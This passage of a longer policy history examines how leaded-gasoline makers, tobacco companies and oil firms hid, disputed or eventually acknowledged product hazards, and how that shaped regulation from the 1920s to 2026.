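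The drivers showed no effect. Among garage workers, stippling was about twice as common with leaded gasoline, at roughly 26 of 57 men compared with 5 of 21. Chance could just about produce that gap in groups so small, so the result was a reason for concern and for a larger study. The study included no children, and no one in it had used the fuel for much more than two years.

The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled distribution and use. Howell and colleagues, writing for the committee, acknowledged that they had studied few men for a short time, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body led to poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They wanted the Surgeon General to draft regulations for the states to enforce, and Congress to pay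 for continued research. Some members were blunter in private, and Edsall worried about presenting "a half-baked report".

Kovarik found that one member's estimate of public exposure on city streets relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. When independent researchers measured street air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the estimate implied.

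### Forty years of industry research

Sales resumed in the spring of 1926. Ethyl agreed to a label saying that the gasoline contained lead and was for use only as motor fuel, not for cleaning. The label warned about skin contact but not exhaust, repeating the partial acknowledgment of 1924. The government's draft rules, *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*, were a model for states to adopt. For factories, they called for regular blood tests, ventilation, a dye to discourage people from cleaning with the fuel, and monthly reports of poisonings. Only a voluntary ceiling limited the lead in gasoline, at 3 cubic centimeters of tetraethyl lead per gallon, about what refiners already used. The industry later got the ceiling raised to 4.

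Congress never funded the research the committee had asked for. Kehoe argued that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies, under Public Health Service supervision. He became Ethyl's medical director while also running a university laboratory named after Kettering. He held that lead in the body was natural, that the body could cope with it, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults. He said the public was far below that level. Doctors used his thresholds to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

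For four decades almost nobody else studied the question. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop disparaging Ethyl gasoline, on the ground that the fuel was entirely safe for the public. By then most American gasoline contained lead.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, challenged Kehoe's position. While measuring lead in meteorites to date the Earth, he had found that modern contamination kept spoiling his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He argued that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult" and that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were the result of pollution. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified at Senate hearings in 1966. Patterson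 lost research funding over his stand, but later work on polar ice and ocean sediment confirmed his findings.

### The federal rules

The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the federal government the authority that Henderson had found missing. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe how they drafted the first federal health-based rule on lead in gasoline as junior EPA staff. The agency proposed it in February 1972, aiming to keep lead in air below 2 micrograms per cubic meter. Industry attacked the evidence linking lead in air to lead in blood, and in January 1973 the EPA proposed a new version that relied more on children's exposure to contaminated dirt and dust. A lobbyist for an additive manufacturer offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and an industry delegation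 told the EPA's head that people needed lead for growth. An environmental group then won a court order that gave the agency 30 days to decide. The EPA issued the rule on 6 December 1973, aiming to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% by 1980.

Health was only one reason for removing lead. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to install to meet limits on other pollutants, and a separate EPA rule required unleaded fuel for those cars. General Motors, which had launched the additive, now had a commercial reason to do without it. It had announced in 1970 that it would build cars to run on unleaded gasoline.

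Ethyl and other manufacturers sued. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the health rule, but in March 1976 the full court upheld it five to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The majority held that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without proving that gasoline lead had already injured people. The ruling reversed the burden of proof that Howard and Kehoe had insisted on in 1925.

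The EPA tightened its limit on lead in gasoline in stages. Minnesota's legislature tried to ban leaded gasoline, but federal preemption stopped it, according to Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. The state petitioned Congress instead, and a much lower federal limit of 0.1 gram per gallon took effect on 1 January 1986. By 1990 Congress had passed a complete ban for road vehicles, which began in 1996. Small piston aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, report that nearly 80% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in the late 1970s, and under 5% did in the early 1990s. Bans on lead in paint and plumbing helped, but blood lead levels closely followed the amount of lead in gasoline from year to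 year.

### What the halt forestalled

Some of the evidence fits forestalling well. Ethyl acted within days of the announcement of a federal conference, while local bans were in force. Cumming then cited the industry's assurances as his reason for expecting that no compulsion would be needed. But the forestalling model requires restraint that is hard to undo, and Ethyl ended the halt within a year. The halt seems to have worked mainly by allowing time for a study that then cleared the product.

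The halt probably did not prevent a federal ban. The Surgeon General could not have imposed one, and neither Kovarik nor Rosner and Markowitz describe a bill in Congress that the halt could have stopped. Congress probably could have legislated. It had regulated food since 1906, and in 1912 it had taxed white phosphorus matches out of existence because they poisoned the workers who made them. In 1918 the Supreme Court had struck down a ban on shipping goods made by child labor, but it had distinguished that ban from bans on goods that were themselves harmful. The obstacle was political. Henderson thought Congress might act only if leaded gasoline killed enough people quickly, and he expected the poisoning to be too gradual for that.

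State bans were more likely. New York State's health commissioner told the conference that many health boards were unsure what to do and that most would accept the Surgeon General's opinion. The 1926 report was therefore very influential, though not binding. New York City lifted its ban after just over three years.

Rosner and Markowitz found that most public health officials in 1925 thought it unfair to ban the fuel without proof of harm. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, had interviewed 170 men who handled the fuel and found no poisoning, and the committee found no symptoms either. That officials followed the evidence they had is a fair defense of the verdict of January 1926, but a weaker defense of what came before and after. The companies had declined Henderson's independent study in 1922 and had controlled what the Bureau of Mines could publish. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health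 official, wrote an unsigned editorial vouching for the fuel in the *American Journal of Public Health* while consulting for Ethyl.

The committee also did not examine substitutes, which would have made a ban look cheaper. Kovarik accuses the industry of lying about them. Kettering told the conference that alcohol and some other fuels prevented knock, but said this was not possible for the great bulk of gasoline. There were real doubts about the supply of substitutes. Yet in September 1925 Howard privately told Kettering that blends with benzene, a coal product, prevented knock as well as Ethyl gasoline or better.

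New Jersey shut down a plant within about two years of the first warnings, because the deaths were visible and the state had the power to act. Regulation of the exhaust hazard, which the companies never conceded, took much longer. A federal health limit came 51 years after the 1922 warnings, and a ban came after 74. But that limit came only three years after Congress created the authority to set one, despite fierce industry opposition, which suggests that the missing authority delayed regulation more than the voluntary halt did.

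The regulation most plausibly lost in 1925 was the modest law that Henderson asked for. The assurances that calmed Cumming also made it easy to leave the Public Health Service without the power or money to investigate. When the agency measured the air in Los Angeles, Cincinnati and Philadelphia in the early 1960s, it found high levels of lead. It might have found them decades earlier if it had kept looking after 1926.

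## Tobacco: decades of denial, then an admission and a request for regulation

American cigarette companies denied for more than forty years that smoking caused disease. Then the largest of them, Philip Morris, admitted it and spent nine years asking Congress for regulation. Amodei has cited cigarette makers as an example of the silence that AI companies should avoid, but Philip Morris's request is also an unusually well-documented case of a company seeking a law on its own product. Health warnings became compulsory in 1966, 13 years after a chemist at a cigarette company summarized the evidence on lung cancer. The federal government gained power over the contents of cigarettes in 2009, 56 years after the summary.

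### What the companies knew and what they promised

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three years later his colleague Alan Rodgman wrote that cigarette smoke contained several compounds that cause or may cause cancer, and that the company needed a way to remove nearly all of them. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist met leading researchers in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer.

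Much of this evidence was published in journals that any doctor could read. Only company insiders knew what the companies had measured themselves and that company scientists believed the outside studies. Rodgman wrote in 1962 that Reynolds had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because the data concerned carcinogens or patentable material. The executives' beliefs are less clear. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, recalled that in 1953 many of them expected the cancer claims to prove false.

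In January 1954 five companies, including Philip Morris and Reynolds, published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". The advertisement ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people. In it the companies questioned the cancer research, said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" and to cooperate closely with public health officials. George Weissman, a Philip Morris vice president, said that year that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew it was harming customers. Kehoe had made much the same promise for leaded gasoline in 1925, and in both cases the companies would decide what counted as proof.

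They did not keep these promises. The first scientific chairman of the industry's research committee testified in 1960 that it had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke. In 1989 only one in six of the scientists it funded said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. A search of a database of more than 63,000 papers on smoking found fewer than 100 by 29 leading industry scientists and executives. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described its strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

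It is hard to say how much the Frank Statement itself delayed regulation. No federal rule was close in 1954, and the Surgeon General did not call smoking a cause of lung cancer until 1957. Public opinion was unsettled in January 1954, when 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, compared with 92% in 1999.

Cigarette companies had sometimes mentioned the danger themselves. Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, argues that competition pushed them to do so. A firm that reminds smokers of their fears and then offers a "safer" brand takes customers from its rivals, while the whole industry shares the loss when some smokers quit. Small firms therefore gain most from such advertising. Calfee found that it helped cause the 1952–54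 drop in sales, the fastest between the Depression and a 1983 tax increase. The FTC then adopted guides that eliminated nearly all health claims, and in 1960 it arranged an industry agreement to stop advertising tar and nicotine levels.

If Calfee is right, regulators suppressed a form of partial acknowledgment. But tar advertisements reassured smokers as well as warning them, and the information was worth less than it seemed in 1985. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts*, explain that smokers compensated for low-yield cigarettes by inhaling harder or covering the ventilation holes, so the lower readings did not benefit public health.

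### How a warning rule became a weaker law

On 11 January 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Klebe (1979), in *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*, notes that the tobacco industry, like the other groups consulted, could veto any proposed committee member. That made it harder for the industry to dismiss the findings.

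The Surgeon General had lacked authority over leaded gasoline in 1925, but the FTC believed its power over unfair and deceptive practices already allowed it to act against cigarettes. It announced its plan within a week and issued a rule in June. All packs from January 1965, and all advertisements from July, would have to warn that smoking is "dangerous to health" and "may cause death from cancer and other diseases", in the version given by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy.

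The historian Sarah Milov told Friedman of History.com that the industry preferred regulation by Congress because it expected lawmakers to protect its interests. A House committee asked the FTC to wait while Congress studied the question, and the FTC agreed. In July 1965 Congress passed the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965). From January 1966 every pack had to carry the warning "Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", which no longer included the words "death" and "cancer".

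The act also barred anyone, including the states and the FTC, from requiring any other health statement on packs or any health statement in advertisements. The advertising provision expired in July 1969. According to *Cigarette Labeling*, by the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, the House had wanted to block the FTC permanently and the Senate for three years, and they settled on four. The act's stated purposes included protecting commerce as well as informing the public.

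The law put a warning on packs one year later than the FTC's rule would have, with weaker wording, and kept warnings out of advertisements until the manufacturers accepted them in a 1972 settlement with the FTC. This comparison assumes that the FTC's rule would have survived a lawsuit. Congress deliberately left open in the act whether the agency had the power to issue the rule.

An early FTC review found that the warning label had no effect on consumption and that sales rose in the first two months, according to *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns*. But the label helped the companies in court, where they could argue that smokers had been warned. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critical article on the 2009 act, describes the companies as the long-run winners in 1965, because federal preemption blocked state and local controls on cigarette advertising.

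Smokers could still bring some lawsuits against the companies despite the federal preemption clause. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the 1965 wording blocked state regulations but not smokers' claims for damages. Congress had replaced that wording in an act it completed in 1970, and the new version blocked some failure-to-warn claims. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the Court allowed smokers to sue under state fraud law over claims made for "light" cigarettes.

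The industry later used both voluntary and binding restraints to avoid rules it found more troublesome. In August 1970 the FTC reversed its 1960 position and proposed making companies print tar and nicotine levels in their advertisements. It suspended the proposal when they agreed to do so voluntarily. The agreement clearly forestalled regulation, although smokers got the same figures. In 1985 and 1986, 26 states passed laws requiring warnings on smokeless tobacco. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning* describes how the manufacturers then negotiated for a federal warning that would override the state ones.

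### Britain's voluntary agreements

The British government relied on agreements with the tobacco industry instead of a statute. The Royal College of Physicians reported on the dangers of smoking in 1962. The government reached its first agreement on pack labels in the early 1970s, and some packs carried advice such as "leave a long stub". Britain did not make warnings mandatory until 1991, 25 years after the United States. The first mandatory warnings covered 6% of the pack, and the government introduced them only because of a European directive that it had opposed.

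Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, cite a 1989 strategic planning paper for a major British-based tobacco company, which showed that the companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective. Drawing also on other research, Gilmore and colleagues conclude that the industry promoted the agreements to head off mandatory rules and gain credibility with ministers. The companies quietly circumvented the agreements, and children still saw a great deal of tobacco advertising after an agreement meant to limit it.

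This is the strongest evidence of forestalling in the history of tobacco, because it includes both a motive and a long delay. It also fits Egorov and Harstad's model of a regulator that waits. It fits the model of Maxwell and colleagues less well, because the companies could and did break their promises. British ministers may also have waited because tobacco taxes brought in a great deal of revenue.

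### Liggett breaks ranks

In August 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, which it considered a drug. The agency aimed mainly to stop young people from starting to smoke (FDA 1995). Leaked company documents and whistleblowers had described how manufacturers controlled nicotine levels, but the companies still denied that nicotine was addictive. The FDA issued its rule in August 1996, and Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued to overturn it.

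Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, with about 2% of the market, settled with 22 states in March 1997. It acknowledged that smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry had marketed to minors. It also agreed to put an addiction warning on its packs and give the states internal documents. Liggett had good reason to settle, because the lawsuits could have bankrupted it. As Calfee's reasoning predicts, a company that small also stood to lose little from a general fall in smoking.

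Three months later the other large companies agreed to a proposed national settlement that would have given the FDA limited authority over tobacco. Liggett's defection probably weakened their position, though they already faced the same state lawsuits and a federal court had recently upheld much of the FDA's claim to authority. The settlement needed congressional approval and never got it. In 1998 the Senate considered a stricter bill, which also failed.

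That November, 46 states settled with Philip Morris and other manufacturers for $206 billion over 25 years. The Master Settlement Agreement also restricted marketing, especially to young people, and led to the release of millions of internal documents. Because courts can enforce them, these restrictions work much like binding rules, although no legislature voted for them. Luff argues in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation* that courts have regulated tobacco better than legislatures have, but estimates that the litigation makes the industry pay only about one-twentieth of the costs that smoking imposes on society.

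### Philip Morris admits the hazard in stages

In October 1997 Philip Morris told the Senate Judiciary Committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", but insisted that a proper definition required intoxication and physical withdrawal. It promised to stop debating the point outside court. In October 1999 the company said on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases, and described smoking as addictive in the usual sense of the word.

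In February 2000, Philip Morris denied in a letter sent on its behalf to the Securities and Exchange Commission that its website was a public admission that cigarettes cause illness. Later that month, one of its executives told the *New York Times* that the company was open to some government regulation. After criticism that year, it said it agreed that smoking was addictive. The request for regulation therefore emerged alongside the admission rather than simply following from it.

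Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018), in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, trace the legal reasons for Philip Morris's admission. Years earlier the Tobacco Institute had called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because it undermined the defense that people chose to smoke. By 1999 an admission had become useful because the company could tell juries that it had informed smokers of the danger. The federal government had also just sued the industry for racketeering. Philip Morris argued that the suit could succeed only if fraud was likely to continue, and that its new website made this impossible. The argument failed, and in 2006 a federal court barred the companies from denying that nicotine is addictive.

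The company also had reasons to ask for regulation. Mark Berlind, a Philip Morris lawyer, argued in a privileged paper quoted by Landman, a critic of the industry, that if courts upheld the FDA's authority over cigarettes as drugs or devices, the agency might have to ban them because they could never be safe and effective. He recommended supporting a new law that would let adults keep choosing to smoke. This suggests the company was trying to replace a threatening rule with a milder one, as it had in 1965.

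McDaniel and Malone (2005) drew on about 3,000 internal documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* and concluded that the company sought regulation mainly to repair its reputation. A poll it commissioned in March 2001 found that 50% of adults viewed the company unfavorably, but only 35% did after learning that it supported FDA regulation. The company also found that 63% thought regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe. Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that regulation would help Philip Morris be seen as a normal company. The company considered some regulation inevitable and expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a Democratic one.

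Philip Morris drafted model legislation, gave bill language to members of Congress and lobbied for two bills in 2001 while obscuring its support for them. When a Senate aide proposed repealing the 1965 federal preemption clause, the company's chief lobbyist said it would do everything in its power to kill any such bill.

At the same time, the company continued to take voluntary steps, setting up a youth smoking prevention department in 1998 with a budget of $100 million a year. In *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017) found that worries about regulation prompted this work. Earlier research they cite found that such programs had forestalled effective laws.

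### Who gained from the 2009 act

Other manufacturers opposed FDA regulation, and one rival's lobbyist called Philip Morris's positions "nuts". These companies may have feared that the law would protect the market leader. Limits on advertising and new products make it harder for a small brand to overtake Marlboro, which is a way of raising rivals' costs. Alan Blum, a physician and longtime critic of the industry, suggested calling the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act". A Philip Morris lawyer told a congressman that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because their opposition would keep the bill from looking pro-tobacco.

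Barker's *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), written shortly before the law passed, calls the bill regulatory capture and compares it with the federal regulation that railroads supported in the 1880s. Barker objects that the bill allowed only Congress to ban cigarettes, exempted menthol from a ban on flavorings and stopped the FDA from raising the purchase age above 18. He also fears that it would overwhelm the agency, as its commissioner had warned in 2007. David Kessler, who had led the FDA when it tried to regulate tobacco in 1996, supported the bill.

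A comparison of the company's aims in 2001 with the final law gives a more mixed picture.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 act does |
|---|---|---|
| Pack warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Requires images on the top half of the front and back |
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Bans them |
| Claims of reduced risk | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Judges them by the effect on the whole population |
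| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | Lets the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| State rules on pack warnings | Keep federal preemption | Keeps federal preemption |

The company lost on the first three and won on the last two, which mattered most to its survival. It had already accepted much of this by 2004, when it backed a bill that four leading health organizations also supported. McDaniel and Malone suspected that it did so knowing the bill would fail, but its continued support through 2009 makes that less likely. Philip Morris had about half of the US cigarette market in both 2009 and 2019, so the law did not visibly enlarge its share, though it may have helped preserve it.

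### Whether the admission hastened the law

The strongest case for Philip Morris's influence is that it split the industry. In 1998, when the large companies opposed the tobacco bill, it won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the number needed to end debate. In 2004, with Philip Morris in favor, 78 senators voted for FDA regulation. The comparison is rough, because the 1998 bill also contained a large increase in cigarette taxes. But the company used polling to persuade Republicans that regulation would appeal to suburban voters, and its support made it hard to argue that the bill would destroy the industry.

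Even so, its support was not enough to pass a law. The 2004 bill died in negotiations between the House and Senate. Democrats took control of Congress in 2007, and in 2008 the House approved a similar bill by 326 to 102, but President Bush's administration threatened a veto and the Senate did not vote. After Barack Obama became president, the Senate passed the bill by 79 to 17, and he signed it in June 2009. The Senate majority had barely changed since 2004, but the House leadership and the president had, which suggests that the election results determined when the bill became law.

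The admission seems to have mattered less than the lobbying. The public had known for decades that smoking was dangerous, and the FDA did not need the admission to conclude that nicotine was addictive. Disclosures that the companies had tried to prevent did more to change opinion, and they helped the lawsuits that made the company want a settlement with the public. In that sense the admission was largely a result of the pressure for regulation.

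Philip Morris's earlier resistance also counts against any credit for its later help. In March 2000, in the case the companies had brought, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had not given the FDA authority over tobacco. Had one justice in the majority voted the other way, the agency could have enforced its 1996 rule at once. Instead it had to wait for the 2009 act, and it reissued most of the rule in 2010. The company's support probably did not speed up regulation by as many years as its lawsuit delayed it.

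The second period, though, seems to offer more support than the first for the view that acknowledgment hastened regulation. The 1965 act displaced a stronger rule an agency had already written, while the 2009 act gave an agency a power that the Supreme Court had said it lacked. In both cases the largest companies turned to Congress to escape an agency. But in 2009 health organizations had more influence over the terms, and Philip Morris had publicly said for years that it wanted a law, which made it harder for the company to back out.

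### Where US regulation stands

The 2009 act is still the main federal law on cigarettes in 2026, but the FDA has struggled to use its strongest powers. It issued image warnings in 2011, and several manufacturers, including Liggett, persuaded an appeals court to strike them down the next year. The agency completed a second set in 2020. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels* gives October 2023 as their effective date, but lawsuits delayed them. In 2025, American packs still carried the four text warnings that Congress wrote in 1984. More than 120 countries require image warnings.

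The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, it also proposed cutting nicotine to a level that would make cigarettes minimally addictive. The Trump administration withdrew the menthol ban later that month, and the FDA had not made the nicotine limit binding by the end of 2025. Congress raised the minimum purchase age to 21 in 2019, with the support of Philip Morris's parent company, now called Altria. Smoking still kills nearly half a million Americans a year.

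## Fossil fuels: early research, public doubt and BP's break with the industry

The oil industry learned about global warming from scientists who were telling the government much the same thing. By the late 1970s Exxon had its own research program, but a decade later it joined a lobbying coalition that told the public the science was too uncertain to justify limits on emissions. In 1997 BP, one of the world's largest oil companies, publicly accepted the risk while most of its rivals kept disputing it. The European Union has limited carbon dioxide from power plants and factories since 2005. The United States adopted its first federal limits, on cars, in 2010 and repealed them in February 2026.

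### Warnings that the government also received

In November 1959 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil trade association, marked the industry's centenary with a symposium at Columbia University. Franta's *On its hundredth birthday in 1959, Edward Teller warned the oil industry* describes how Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, explained in his speech that burning fuel adds carbon dioxide to the air and warms the planet. Teller said a 10% increase in carbon dioxide would be enough to melt the ice caps and submerge New York. He was right about the mechanism but badly wrong about the amount, as the concentration has since risen by more than a third without doing either.

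API president Frank Ikard repeated the warning in 1965, when he summarized a new pollution report by President Johnson's science advisers at the API's annual meeting. He told members that by 2000 carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas might cause "marked changes in climate beyond local or even national efforts", according to DeSmog's *'Time is Running Out,' American Petroleum Institute Chief Said in 1965 Speech*. Three years later the Stanford Research Institute, which the API had hired to study air pollutants, told it that carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot, as Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar* reports.

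| Year | Statement | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Teller's speech | Invited guests, including officials and academics; later published |
| 1965 | Ikard's speech | API members; printed in the API's proceedings |
| 1968 | Stanford Research Institute report | The API |
| 1977 | Briefing by Exxon scientist James Black | Exxon executives |
| 1982 | Exxon briefing on the greenhouse effect | Exxon managers, marked as proprietary |
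| 1982 onward | Papers by Exxon scientists | Readers of scientific journals |
| 1991 | Shell's film *Climate of Concern* | The public, especially schools and universities |
| 1997 | BP's speech at Stanford | The public |

No regulator acted on any of the statements made before 1997. Secrecy can't be the main reason, because Ikard was describing a White House report that anyone could read. The law also provided a suitable power, which it had not done for leaded gasoline in 1925. The Clean Air Act of 1970 listed effects on climate among the harms that could justify regulation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the act covered greenhouse gases. The EPA had the authority for almost forty years before it set a limit on them.

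### How good Exxon's forecasts were

In 1979 Exxon fitted a tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the ocean. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how well the company's scientists understood global warming, using 32 internal documents and 72 journal articles. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 projections of future temperatures. Company scientists had modeled 12 of the projections, usually with academic collaborators, and had taken the other four from outside research.

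Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures recorded from its publication up to 2019. One test used the warming per decade. Another used the warming per unit of extra heat that greenhouse gases trapped, so that a model did not fail just because people burned more or less fuel than projected. A projection passed if the difference between forecast and observation was within the margin of error. Between 63% and 83% passed, depending on the test and whether scenarios from the same graph counted separately. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, which matches independent forecasts from the same period within the margin of error.

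A vague forecast can pass that kind of test easily, so they also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection ÷ typical error of a forecast of no warming)

If a forecast of no warming misses by 0.4°C and a projection misses by 0.1°C, the projection scores 75%. A score below zero means that predicting no warming would have been more accurate. The company's own models averaged 72% on warming over time and 75% on warming per unit of trapped heat. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on warming over time.

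The earliest projection, a graph from outside research that Black used in 1977, scored lowest. It forecast so much warming that its score was below zero on both measures. Exxon's executives began with this exaggerated forecast but had good ones by the early 1980s. The 1982 briefing scored 82% for warming over time, although it narrowly failed the pass-or-fail test.

Two of the three authors had given expert input to some lawsuits against oil companies. But the temperature records are public and the method is standard for judging climate models, so a biased result would be easy to expose. Sixteen overlapping projections from one company are a small sample, but they show that Exxon had no scientific basis for calling climate models useless.

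Five of the 12 documents were journal papers, and Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists did. Exxon had little internal knowledge of the hazard, in the sense used for tobacco and leaded gasoline. But it kept private its own opinion of the evidence, which would have been persuasive coming from an oil company.

### The turn to public doubt

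Franta, in *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming*, dates the API's first misleading public statements to 1980, based on one archival document. An organized campaign came later, when oil companies, coal producers, utilities, carmakers and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, a year after Hansen's testimony had put the subject on front pages. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, reports that the coalition contested climate science, commissioned economic studies of the cost of emissions limits, ran public relations campaigns and lobbied politicians.

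Its members knew more about the science than they admitted publicly. In a primer drafted for the coalition in 1995, a Mobil scientist wrote that the basic greenhouse effect is "well established and cannot be denied" and rejected the main theories that attributed the warming to other causes. The coalition dropped the section rebutting those theories before circulating the primer.

The French company Total followed a similar course. Christophe Bonneuil, Pierre-Louis Choquet and Benjamin Franta reported in 2021 that its staff magazine had described the danger in 1971. By the late 1980s the company was promoting doubt. In the late 1990s it publicly accepted the science but favored policies that would delay controls or leave fossil fuels largely alone.

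Shell's 1991 film warned of floods, famine and refugees, and cited a "uniquely broad consensus of scientists" in support. Yet Shell stayed in the coalition until 1998. It acknowledged the hazard to schoolchildren while paying a trade group to dispute it to lawmakers in Washington.

The coalition's main target was the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for rich countries. In July 1997, five months before governments agreed on it, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. President Bush rejected it in March 2001, citing the cost, the exemption for countries such as China and the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". Later that year, according to the environmental news outlet Grist, the State Department prepared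 talking points for a meeting with the coalition, including that Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you".

Diplomats flatter lobbyists, so those talking points probably overstate the coalition's influence on Bush. Ratification needed 67 votes in a Senate that had passed the 1997 resolution 95 to 0, and labor unions and coal-state senators opposed the treaty for their own reasons. But the coalition had been trying to sway opinion for eight years by then, so that vote doesn't prove it was irrelevant. Its budget was $500,000 to $2 million a year. Judging by the record, the coalition probably made an already likely rejection more certain and gave Bush a scientific excuse for it.

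### Exxon's reply

ExxonMobil denies that "Exxon knew" about climate change and hid it. When the 2023 study appeared, a spokesman said that its accusers "are wrong in their conclusions". The company argues that its scientists published their work, that their views changed along with everyone else's, and that critics quote internal debates selectively. It also objects that researchers have blamed Exxon for skeptical newspaper advertisements that Mobil ran before the companies merged in 1999. In December 2019 a New York judge ruled that the state had failed to prove that ExxonMobil misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules.

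The point about publication is a good one, and some of the documents Supran and colleagues used came from an archive that ExxonMobil itself had put online. But the charge that matters for regulation concerns what the company told the public. In 2000, after the merger, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions", although his own scientists had been making them for almost twenty years. The New York ruling has little bearing on this charge either, because that case was about accounting.

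ExxonMobil later acknowledged the risk and, from 2009, said that it favored a carbon tax. In 2021 Greenpeace published a secret recording in which an ExxonMobil lobbyist called the tax a talking point that would never become law. A company risks little by supporting a tax that it is sure legislators will reject. The chief executive disowned the lobbyist's remarks.

### BP breaks ranks

In a speech at Stanford University on 19 May 1997, BP's chief executive, John Browne, said of the link between greenhouse gases and climate change that "the possibility cannot be discounted". He said it was time to act before anyone had conclusive proof (*Climate Change Speech*). BP left the Global Climate Coalition at about the same time. An industry figure said of Browne in the Los Angeles Times, "He's out of the church" (*Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*).

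Browne's speech was more cautious than DeSmog's *This is What Happened When Former BP Boss Lord Browne Called for Action on Climate Change* suggests. The article says he endorsed immediate government regulation of emissions, but he called drastic restrictions on carbon "surely wrong" and said that once governments had agreed on objectives, market-based measures would probably work better than regulation alone. He promised to control BP's emissions, pay for research, expand its solar business and work with the Environmental Defense Fund, a US environmental group, on a voluntary trading system.

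By Browne's figures, BP's own operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and its products brought the total to about 95 million. The voluntary limit would therefore apply to less than a tenth of the emissions he had acknowledged. Browne also boasted that BP had cut gas flaring in Norway by more than 80% since 1991. Norway began taxing carbon dioxide from offshore oil and gas that year, so a binding rule probably accounted for some of the cut.

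BP's break with the industry came seven months before governments were due to meet in Kyoto and three weeks after British voters elected a Labour government that had promised to cut carbon dioxide by 20%. That timing fits an attempt to forestall regulation. BP also sold a great deal of natural gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide as coal when burned in a power plant, so a carbon price would hurt coal producers more. But BP stopped paying for the campaign against Kyoto, which a company trying to prevent any binding limit would have had no reason to do. It also had no replacement for oil ready to sell, whereas DuPont was already developing substitutes when it accepted controls on ozone-depleting chemicals.

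### From BP's trading scheme to Europe's

In 1998 Browne promised to cut BP's emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. The company gave each business unit an emissions allowance that it could trade with other units, first in a pilot and then across the group from January 2000. BP reached the target at the end of 2001, nine years early, and said the savings on fuel and wasted gas had more than paid for the cuts.

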